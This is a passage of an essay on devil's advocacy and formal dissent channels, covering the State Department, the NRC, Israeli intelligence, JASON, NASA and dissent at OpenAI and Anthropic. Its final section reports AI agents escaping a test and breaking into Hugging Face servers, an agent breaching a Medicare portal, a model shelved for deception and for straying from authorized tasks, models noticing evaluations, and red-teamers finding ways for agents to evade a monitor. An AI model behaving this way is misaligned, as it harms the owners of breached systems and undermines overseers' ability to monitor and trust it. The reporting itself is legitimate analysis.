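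Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you cannot really argue with someone who is pretending to disagree. The assigned critic has nothing at stake and will not change position, whatever you reply. The majority can answer the objections, go on as before, and feel that it has considered the alternative.

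George Ball, the under secretary of state, sincerely opposed escalation in Vietnam, but the Johnson administration came to treat him as its devil's advocate. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the government, wrote in 1968 that colleagues periodically invited Ball to state his objections. Ball could then feel that he had done his duty, and the others could feel that they had given the other side a full hearing, while the war continued to grow. Ball later wrote that Johnson had adopted the label so that outsiders who heard of his opposition would not think the government was divided. The label also made his objections easier to dismiss.

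### Groups that really disagree

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* tested whether sincere disagreement helps even when everyone starts out wrong. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three students to choose one of four pilots for an airline. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student read only six facts per candidate, and these usually made one of the worse candidates look best. The researchers first asked each student for a preference, then formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed.

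| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |

When every member had all the facts, all 19 groups chose correctly. Groups whose members disagreed mentioned more of the available facts (71 percent, compared with 54 percent in groups whose members agreed) and repeated them more often. Results did not clearly differ between groups in which one member disagreed with the other two and groups in which all three preferred different candidates.

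The benefit of disagreement among people who are all wrong is barely statistically significant. Having one person who is right has a larger effect, but this may partly reflect who that person was, because Schulz-Hardt and colleagues could not assign students to prefer the best candidate. The few who preferred that candidate despite misleading evidence may have been unusually good judges or unusually persuasive.

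In an earlier experiment, from 2002, Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey compared real with assigned disagreement. They gave about 200 employees and managers a business decision and then let groups choose further articles to read. Groups whose members agreed chose mostly articles that supported their view. A devil's advocate reduced this bias, but real disagreement reduced it more. An assigned critic is therefore probably useful when nobody in the group disagrees, but a poor replacement for a real dissenter.

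### The thin evidence for premortems

Klein has written that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying its causes. He cites a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. As Collins points out in *The premortem*, that study did not assess the quality of the reasons people gave, so it cannot support the word "correctly".

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, had 178 students evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic under five conditions. According to Collins's summary, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. Lower confidence helps only if people were too confident before, and the premortem might have lowered confidence in an excellent plan as much as in a bad one.

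*Improving Planning* reports a better test, which measured what people did. In it, 52 Army cadets worked in teams to plan and carry out six short field exercises. Teams committed fewer fouls and got stuck on one approach less often when they used a premortem than when they used the standard military method, and they took no longer. In a second experiment, 72 people produced about as many reasons and solutions with a premortem as they did by imagining the worst case. The benefit may therefore come from asking about failure at all, rather than from pretending that it has happened. Veinott (2020) still found few controlled experiments on ways of evaluating plans. A premortem takes little enough effort to be worth trying, but a program should not count it as a proven safeguard.

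### Time, harmony and commitment

In the pilot experiment, groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 minutes for groups that agreed. The extra time hardly matters when deciding whether to delay a test by three months, but arguing this way about every decision would slow a program considerably.

Assigned conflict can also reduce harmony in a group. In the 1986 experiment, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to work together again and more accepting of the decision than members of either kind of conflict group. Acceptance matters because the people who lose an argument often have to carry out the result. But these drawbacks may shrink with practice. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, had middle managers use the procedures more than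 once. The conflict groups again made better decisions, and with experience the managers worked faster and liked the procedures more.

Outside the laboratory, the results are less encouraging. *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making* (1996) reports that in top management teams, disagreement about the task was associated with better decisions, and personal friction with worse ones. But De Dreu and Weingart pooled studies of working teams and found that both kinds of conflict were associated with poorer performance. A larger review in 2012 found almost no overall link between disagreement about the task and performance. These are correlations, and poor performance may itself cause conflict. Still, the findings suggest that disagreements about work easily become personal.

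### AI as the critic

A machine has no career or friendships to risk by criticizing a plan. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a machine critic with 12 groups in South Korea, each made up of three "seniors" and one "junior" whose bonus the seniors supposedly controlled. After every eight messages, a language model generated a challenge to the view that was winning. Members became more satisfied with the discussion and the outcome, but did not feel significantly safer speaking up. The study did not measure whether the decisions were better.

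Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, added 12 groups in which the junior could also send objections privately to the AI. It reworded them and posted them as its own, mixed with objections it had invented. This was meant to protect the junior, but juniors' ratings of psychological safety fell from 4.3 to 3.2 on a seven-point scale. Some seniors admitted ignoring the messages because they came from an AI, so the juniors watched the group dismiss their own opinions. (The other 12 groups appear to be those of the 2025 paper, since the juniors' safety scores are identical, so the two papers should not count as separate evidence for AI criticism.)

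Two larger experiments measured whether groups found the right answer. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups of five tried to solve a hidden profile. Some groups had an AI that drew out quiet members and kept track of the facts, but did not argue. Those groups mentioned about three more facts out of 30 than unaided groups did. Yet only 23 percent of them chose the best option, compared with 31 percent of unaided groups, a difference that could easily be chance. If the AI-assisted groups had simply added up the good and bad points they mentioned, 63 percent would have chosen correctly.

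Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested an AI that summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members, and played devil's advocate when a group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It did not know the right answer. All three members chose the best candidate in 57 percent of the 92 groups with AI help and 33 percent of the 46 without. This is the best result so far for an AI in this role, but it is unclear how much the criticism contributed, since the AI had other tasks too. Groups with AI help were much more likely to vote unanimously, and only unanimous groups could count as correct, so some of the gain may have come from helping people agree. Each member had started with facts that favored a different candidate, so the experiment does not show what an AI critic would do for a group that is already united.

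### From an afternoon to a career

Experiments with students can show that a procedure changes what people mention and consider, because the researchers control everything else. They also show that groups miss facts even when nobody has a career to protect. Experts who have worked together for years may do better because they know who knows what, but they may also have learned whose objections they can safely ignore. An engineer who plays devil's advocate every month, rather than once like a student in an experiment, may become like Ball, whose objections were part of the routine.

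Hidden-profile experiments also favor dissent by design, because the group's first choice is nearly always wrong. Suppose that in a real program the first choice is right 90 percent of the time. Disagreement raised the success rate by 19 percentage points when everyone was wrong, so it would correct about 2 percent of all decisions. If dissent also led groups to abandon a correct first choice more than about 2 percent of the time, they would make more mistakes overall. Dissent could still be worthwhile for safety decisions, where wrongly going ahead may do far more harm than waiting. If it does 20 times as much harm, groups could abandon a sound plan about 40 percent of the time before the harm from dissent outweighed the benefit.

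No experiment has reproduced a program that selects its members for years of loyalty and secrecy. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recommend choosing committee members who already disagree, but they note that many important groups stay together through many decisions and cannot be rebuilt for each one. Clearances make this even harder, because a program with no dissenter inside can bring one in only if that person already has a clearance or the decision can wait until they get one.

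## Dissent channels and independent reviewers in closed institutions

A student who plays devil's advocate for an afternoon doesn't risk offending a boss. Some closed institutions have tried to create permanent ways to disagree, which raises harder questions about who may object, who must answer, whether the reviewer can stop the action, and what happens to the person who objects.

Van Schooten and Schwellenbach's *Stifling Dissent* (2020), written for the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, compared the formal dissent channels of several American agencies. Four of these channels worked as follows at the time.

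| | State Department | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Energy Department | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may object? | Employees, on foreign policy | Employees and contractors, on almost any issue | Employees and contractors, on technical safety, health and environmental issues | Employees, on any substantive disagreement |
| Who must answer? | The secretary's policy planning staff | A senior manager, after a panel reports | A senior manager, after a panel reports | The lowest manager with authority over the issue |
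| Can the reviewer stop the action? | No, and there is no appeal | The panel advises and the manager decides, but employees can appeal | The manager decides, but needs a senior official's approval to reject the panel's advice | Managers decide, but the objector can appeal as far as the head of NASA |
| What protects the objector? | A ban on retaliation | A ban on retaliation, and a surrogate for people who want to stay anonymous | A ban on retaliation, though whistleblower law may not cover every objector | No stated route for complaints about retaliation |

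### The State Department promises a reply

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, partly to reduce leaks. The policy planning staff has two working days to acknowledge a message and 30 to 60 to give a substantive reply, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). It does not have to do anything else. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) reports that the chair of the Open Forum, a discussion group for department staff, objected to this from the start.

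Diplomats had sent more than 400 messages through the dissent channel by early 2024, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2024). The yearly number has ranged from 33 in 1977 to two in 2000. Many diplomats regard the channel as a last resort. The foreign service dismisses officers who go too long without a promotion, so a reputation as a troublemaker can end a career. Joseph Cassidy, a retired diplomat, once advised a colleague not to use the channel unless the issue was the most important of her career.

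The ban on retaliation has not always worked. In 1994 two diplomats in Dublin used the channel to oppose a visa for the president of Sinn Féin, the political wing of the Irish Republican Army. The department's inspector general found that the ambassador, Jean Kennedy Smith, had retaliated against them. The secretary of state reprimanded her, but she kept her job.

It is hard to tell how much influence the messages have. The director of policy planning told The Foreign Service Journal (2022) that more than a dozen had arrived in the past year, and that some had prompted a second look at a policy or given officials more confidence in a change they were already considering. Based on the few public messages, the Congressional Research Service thought they may rarely affect policy. But the director was defending his own office, and messages often become public because they concern disputes that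 the dissenters lost.

In 2016, 51 diplomats sent one of the best-known messages in the State Department's Dissent Channel, calling for American military strikes on the Syrian government. Secretary of State John Kerry met several of them and reportedly sympathized, but he could not order the strikes, and President Obama did not. The diplomats had probably received as good a hearing as the channel can provide.

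On July 13, 2021, 23 Americans at the embassy in Kabul sent a message warning that the Afghan government could fall soon after American troops left at the end of August. They asked for evacuation flights to begin by August 1. The next day the White House announced flights for Afghans who had worked for the United States, which officials had already been planning. These flights had carried only about 2,000 people when Kabul fell on August 15. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later noted that the diplomats had not predicted a collapse before the troops left. They had correctly warned that the government was in danger, but like most official forecasters, they thought it would last longer than it did.

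The department keeps these messages confidential, which protects dissenters but hides how leaders responded. In 1975 Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, refused to give a House committee a diplomat's dissent over Cyprus and instead supplied a text that mixed it with other material. In 2023 the department let members of Congress read the Kabul message after a House committee threatened to hold Blinken in contempt.

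Political leaders can also weaken a channel without abolishing it. In 2017 more than 1,000 employees signed a message against President Trump's first travel ban, and the White House press secretary said they should "get with the program or they can go." The State Department's rules still mentioned the channel in May 2026, but AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets*, which summarizes a New York Times report, says that training for new employees no longer does. Ten officers won a union award for a message opposing the dismantling of the foreign aid agency USAID, which the administration closed anyway.

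In the union's 2025 survey, 77 percent of respondents were concerned about a new "fidelity" category in performance reviews, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). In response, the department said that Secretary of State Marco Rubio values candid insights, Axios' *Dangerously low* (2025) reported. Unhappy members may have been more likely to respond, and the union has its own disputes with the administration. Still, an officer whose promotion depends partly on "fidelity" has a reason to avoid the dissent channel, even if nobody punishes dissenters.

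### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission investigates

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, set up its differing professional opinion process in 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island. An objection normally goes to a panel of at least three people who, where possible, understand the subject and work outside the chain of command of everyone involved. One should come from a list the objector provides. The panel and the parties first agree on a written statement of the issues. The panel then reads documents, interviews staff and reports to a senior manager, who decides. Employees can appeal the decision to the agency's executive director for operations.

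Formal dissent sometimes leads to changes. In 2019 an employee who had objected to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handling of a new reactor fuel lost at first, but on appeal he won changes to several of the agency's procedures. The executive director thanked him in writing.

In 2006 the NRC added a second process, called non-concurrence, for staff who disagree with a draft before the agency decides. From 2010 to 2018, staff filed an average of almost 15 non-concurrences and a little over three differing opinions a year. The State Department's dissent channel has averaged five to 10 messages a year for most of its history, although the department's workforce is several times as large as the NRC's. But Harrison (2018) warns in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, a review for the NRC, that filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, so these numbers can't be used to judge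 which agency listens better.

The NRC also publishes surveys of its dissenters. Every respondent to a 2016 survey of people who had filed differing opinions reported at least one bad consequence, such as exclusion from meetings. In an earlier survey, three-quarters of respondents reported poor performance reviews after objecting, and only 32 percent thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). The agency's inspector general confirmed several of the complaints about reviews.

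These surveys cover small groups because few people file objections, and people with a grievance may be more likely to respond. In a 2015 survey of the whole agency, though, 20 percent of respondents did not believe they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation. Troy Pruett, a regional director who had filed objections himself, wrote in 2017 that senior executives had called such filings "nuclear bombs." The State Department publishes no comparable surveys, so nobody can say whether its dissenters fare worse.

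A differing opinion challenges a decision that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has already made, and the answer can come too late to affect it. In December 2016, one of two emergency generators at an Arizona reactor exploded during a test. The reactor's license let it run for only 10 days without that generator. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes how the NRC extended the limit to 62 days and staff formally objected. The agency answered them in June 2017, months after the 62 days had ended.

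In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for deciding such cases from 135 business days to 11–21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff assigned to a case will work on nothing else, and the agency will spend less time on issues it considers less important for safety. Its executive director says the reviews will be just as thorough.

A quick answer could have made a difference in Arizona. But under the faster system, someone has to judge how important an objection is before anyone has investigated it. They can get this wrong, as NASA's managers did when they judged burned O-rings an acceptable risk. The NRC had tried the system on only two cases, both non-concurrences, which is too few to show whether it misses anything.

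The people Harrison interviewed also widely agreed that the NRC would keep both processes even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. That is a respectable reason to have a dissent channel, but one that never changed decisions would not make any reactor safer.

### Israel's permanent devil's advocate

The American channels depend on someone being willing to object, whereas Israeli military intelligence assigns a few officers to do it. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. An official inquiry partly blamed intelligence chiefs' fixed belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel. Days before the attack, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov had written that an Egyptian exercise might be cover for a real invasion, but his superior did not pass the paper on.

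The army then created a small review department, nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra, which is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". Its officers can examine any subject and send papers directly to the head of military intelligence and other senior officials. This removes two of the obstacles that stopped Siman-Tov, because the officers are assigned to disagree and do not need a superior's permission to do so.

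By 2023 senior Israeli officials believed that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, was deterred and mainly wanted calm and economic relief. According to Israeli press reports, the head of the review department warned several times in September that this view might be wrong. On October 7 Hamas attacked Israel and killed about 1,200 people there.

The warnings apparently lacked details about when or how Hamas might attack, so commanders could read them without knowing what to do. The department could not move troops or raise the alert level itself. Its readers also knew that its job was to disagree, so they could discount its warnings, much as people in experiments discounted assigned critics.

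But a sincere dissenter with more specific evidence was not believed either. In 2022 Israel obtained a Hamas plan for an assault much like the one that later took place. In July 2023 an experienced analyst in the army's signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, The New York Times reported. A colonel praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Senior officers therefore heard the contrary view by more than one route and did not believe it. Adding more critics to the review department would probably not have changed their minds.

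### Scientists with clearances and other jobs

JASON is a group of a few dozen scientists, mostly professors, who have advised the American government since 1960. Most have clearances, and they spend several weeks together each summer on questions from defense and other agencies. They choose their own new members. An agency that dislikes a report cannot take away the members' university jobs, so they risk less than an employee would.

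In August 1995 JASON reported that the United States could keep its nuclear weapons reliable without test explosions. President Clinton committed to a complete test ban a few days later. In 2006 the group reviewed research by the weapons laboratories on the plutonium cores of American warheads and agreed that most would last at least a century, which weakened the case for a large new factory to make replacements. In both cases, JASON could check a technical claim that most outsiders were not allowed to see.

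However, JASON usually studies what a sponsor asks it to study, and it can only advise. A sponsor can also stop paying. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, dropped JASON in 2002 after the group refused to admit members DARPA had proposed, and another Pentagon office took over the contract. The Pentagon ended that contract in 2019. The agency that maintains nuclear warheads then gave JASON a contract, so the group's survival came to depend on an agency whose work it reviews.

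In the Team B exercise of 1976, officials chose outside critics of the CIA for their opinions. Conservatives thought the agency was underestimating the Soviet Union, and they had some grounds, because in the 1960s it had predicted fewer Soviet missiles than the Soviets built. The CIA gave three outside panels secret material, and they wrote rival assessments. The most influential panel, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, assessed Soviet aims. Its organizers deliberately picked people who took a more pessimistic view than the CIA did.

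Pipes's panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It predicted that the Soviets would have about 500 of their new Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice as many as they actually had. It found no evidence that the Soviets had a way to detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might have deployed one anyway, a claim that no evidence could have counted against.

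In 1989 a CIA review found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had consistently overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize its nuclear forces. Team B had pushed the CIA further in the wrong direction. Pipes continued to defend the exercise, arguing that the CIA had counted weapons and ignored what Soviet officers wrote about using them. That was a fair question to raise, but the exercise could test only whether the CIA was understating the threat, because no panel argued that the agency was exaggerating it.

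### NASA's second chain of command

After the loss of Columbia in 2003, the accident board recommended that NASA create an engineering authority that would control technical requirements and any waivers of them, but have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA first gave individual experts authority over particular systems. Since 2006, engineering, safety and medical staff have each had a chain of command separate from the program manager's. If they disagree with the manager, both sides can take the dispute up their own chains, as far as NASA's administrator.

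The first serious test came that June, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off its tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them, reasoning that if the shuttle was damaged, its crew could shelter on the International Space Station until a rescue. The two men accepted his decision and did not appeal. Discovery flew safely, though one safe flight is little evidence that Griffin was right. Still, their objection reached the person with final authority, whereas Thiokol's objection before the Challenger launch never did.

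In early 2009, objections did delay a launch. NASA postponed a Discovery flight for about a month because engineers could not yet explain why a fuel valve had broken on the previous mission. In August 2024, after thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule, NASA's managers and technical authorities agreed to bring it back from the space station without its two astronauts, although Boeing thought it was safe. The capsule landed without trouble, and the astronauts came home on another company's spacecraft the following March. NASA's leaders mentioned Challenger and Columbia when they explained the decision. They might have made the same decision without a technical authority, and having another spacecraft available made caution much easier.

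The arrangement is weaker than SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, because NASA's administrator is responsible for schedules and budgets as well as safety and can overrule both chains. It also depends on people continuing to use it. In July 2025 about 300 current and former NASA employees, many anonymously, signed a public letter of dissent against budget and staff cuts. They objected to changing the technical authority for any reason other than safety, and complained of growing "organizational silence".

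### The price of a veto

Letting more people stop the work would make dissent harder to ignore, but it can also leave an institution barely able to function. From the mid-1600s until 1791, any member of the Polish parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign governments bribed members to do so, and during the 30-year reign of Augustus III only one session passed any laws.

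The risk of stopping a safe test by honest mistake also grows with the number of people who can stop it. If 50 people each wrongly object to a safe test 2 percent of the time, independently of the others, and one objection is enough, at least one of them will stop 64 percent of safe tests. Requiring two objectors lowers the figure to 26 percent, but in a compartmentalized program, the one person who can see a real danger may find nobody able to second the objection.

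It may be better to let one person stop the work briefly but require higher approval for a longer stop. Any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord when something looks wrong. A team leader then comes to help, and the line stops only if they cannot fix the problem in time. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes something similar for AI training, where longer pauses need more senior approval. False alarms would then delay work by minutes or hours instead of months, though a saboteur could still trigger repeated pauses.

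A veto helps only when stopping is the safe choice, as it usually is with a launch or a test. The diplomats in Kabul wanted their government to start flights, and the Israeli analyst wanted the army to take a possible attack seriously. A veto would not have helped them, because the danger came from doing nothing.

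## Secrecy and dissent at AI companies

Most employees of AI companies do not need a security clearance, and few handle secrets that the Espionage Act covers. Their employers keep them discreet through confidentiality agreements, the threat of dismissal, and shares that may be worth millions of dollars. Since 2024 some of these employees have warned publicly about dangers in their companies' work. Nearly all the well-documented cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and in several the employee and the company disagree about what happened.

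### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Anyone who did not sign within 60 days stood to lose shares they had already earned. The agreement was confidential, so people who signed could not explain their silence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), a commentary that argues for stronger laws.

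After journalists published the terms, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. But a threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out, as Ellsberg argued about the risk of prosecution. These agreements are the best-documented attempt by an AI company to suppress criticism, because the terms were in writing and OpenAI withdrew them, though nobody knows how many warnings, if any, they prevented.

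In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws covered only reports of crimes, when many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with each company's board, regulators and independent experts, and the freedom to go public if that failed. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names.

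OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Altman was then one of the board members who led the committee, so an employee worried about his decisions would have been reporting them partly to him. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had signed the letter, gave OpenAI credit for dropping the exit terms. But he said staff might still fear being fired and sued, as The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reported.

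Other complaints from that year are harder to judge because they rest only on the accounts of two men in conflict with OpenAI. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed in April, said its personnel department had given him a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak defenses against espionage. His account, which thezvi relays in *OpenAI #8*, is troubling if true, since the board's job is to oversee management.

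### Whistleblower laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the first American law to protect AI whistleblowers specifically. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and show the reports to their directors every quarter. These requirements go further than the State Department's Dissent Channel, which promises only one substantive reply.

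SB 53 protects an employee's warning about a danger only when the risk is catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not proof, but most early warnings concern something smaller or vaguer. The law also does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper.

The European Union's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, and since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. A whistleblower has to suspect a breach to be protected under this law, but neglecting a danger can be a breach because the act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks.

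In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Neither version had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in late August.

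Retaliation is hard to prove under any of these laws. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. The federal bill would stop companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration, so a court could at least examine the evidence.

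### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

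Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares there would have vested, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. He was more measured about Anthropic in an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, saying he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. But he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners or skip oversight steps. He also described what sometimes seemed like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

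Coxon did not say that anyone had silenced him or hidden a particular fact. Two employees still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him, including Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger called Coxon correct and said Anthropic had no plan yet. Staff in a classified program could hardly have had that exchange in public.

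It also had a quick political effect. Within two days, people close to the talks were saying that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated a bipartisan AI safety bill that three senators were negotiating (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Szilard's petition, by contrast, never reached Truman. But Coxon's warning was very general and gave legislators little to check.

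### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's side of the investigation.

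OpenAI said its own inquiry found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In a statement carried by ABC News, the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

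Korbak, Wang and Balesni told their side on social media and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, published on October 8. In their *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they also deny leaking information to the press about models that would be harder to monitor.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | The researcher's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI told him, only orally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job, and that he tried to follow policies the company was still writing. |
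| Wang | Co-leader of a program on arguments for the safety of AI systems | OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes. |
| Balesni | Safety tests, and talks with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor | He says board members and senior executives knew of the talks, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests. |

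Both sides agree that the three handled sensitive information, but mainly disagree about whether the rules were clear and whether anyone broke them. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish details about former employees, but without those details outsiders cannot tell who is right, so the claim of retaliation remains disputed and unproven.

The researchers' warning about a chilling effect holds whether or not the dismissals were justified. If OpenAI employees do not know which act broke the rules, cautious ones will avoid anything that might, and may call outside evaluators less often. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organizations, which would help in either case. Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so open disagreement was fairly common there. No published survey shows whether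 it has declined since.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or restrict its access. OpenAI has not ended the work so far. On October 22 METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which was critical of the company. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had spent three weeks with deep access to the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it. They also found that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. In response, OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

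### A shelved model and a late notice

Days before news of the dismissals came out, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorized.

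This is the best evidence that a warning can change a major decision at an AI company. OpenAI had strong reasons to go ahead because it was competing hard with Anthropic and preparing to go public. The warning had two advantages over the one that Thiokol's engineers gave NASA. It consisted of test results that managers could compare with a standard, whereas Roger Boisjoly could not put a number on his concern. The model also had to meet that standard before release, so nobody had to prove that it would do harm.

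Still, the delay was fairly short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay does not show that the company would stop for a year. Tests may also become less reliable at giving warnings. Coxon told Mills that AI systems now routinely detect when someone is testing them. A model that does so may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes a passed test weaker evidence than a failed one.

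OpenAI was much slower to deal with an incident in Australia. In June 2026 one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, so for about three months the people responsible for the portal could not check what the agent had done there. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

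It is well documented that the notice was late, but not why. Staff may have missed the breach at first, disagreed about who should report it, or decided to keep it quiet. Only the last would be suppression. OpenAI has also disclosed a good deal voluntarily. By mid-October, according to Fortune, it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, though most dated from May or June.

### Evaluators inside the companies

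Both companies have since given outsiders more regular access. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within a scope agreed with OpenAI.

The companies kept some control over publication. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. An evaluator can refuse to delay, but may find it hard to do so if it hopes to keep its access. These arrangements also differ from bank supervision, since a bank cannot choose its examiners or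 ask them to leave.

METR's review of part of Anthropic's risk report, published on October 20, shows how much redactions can matter. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

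The review's public version left out some examples that had led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was able to tell readers this, but without the examples they cannot judge how serious the weakness was. In 1945, the Interim Committee got no such warning when the scientific panel's summary left out the Franck Report's forecast of an arms race.

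### Which disputes outsiders see

These cases are a biased sample, because the public mostly learns of disputes in which somebody spoke, lost the argument, and was able to make the dispute public. When a manager listens to a worried engineer and fixes the problem, nobody resigns and no reporter investigates. Outsiders also do not hear about engineers who decide to say nothing.

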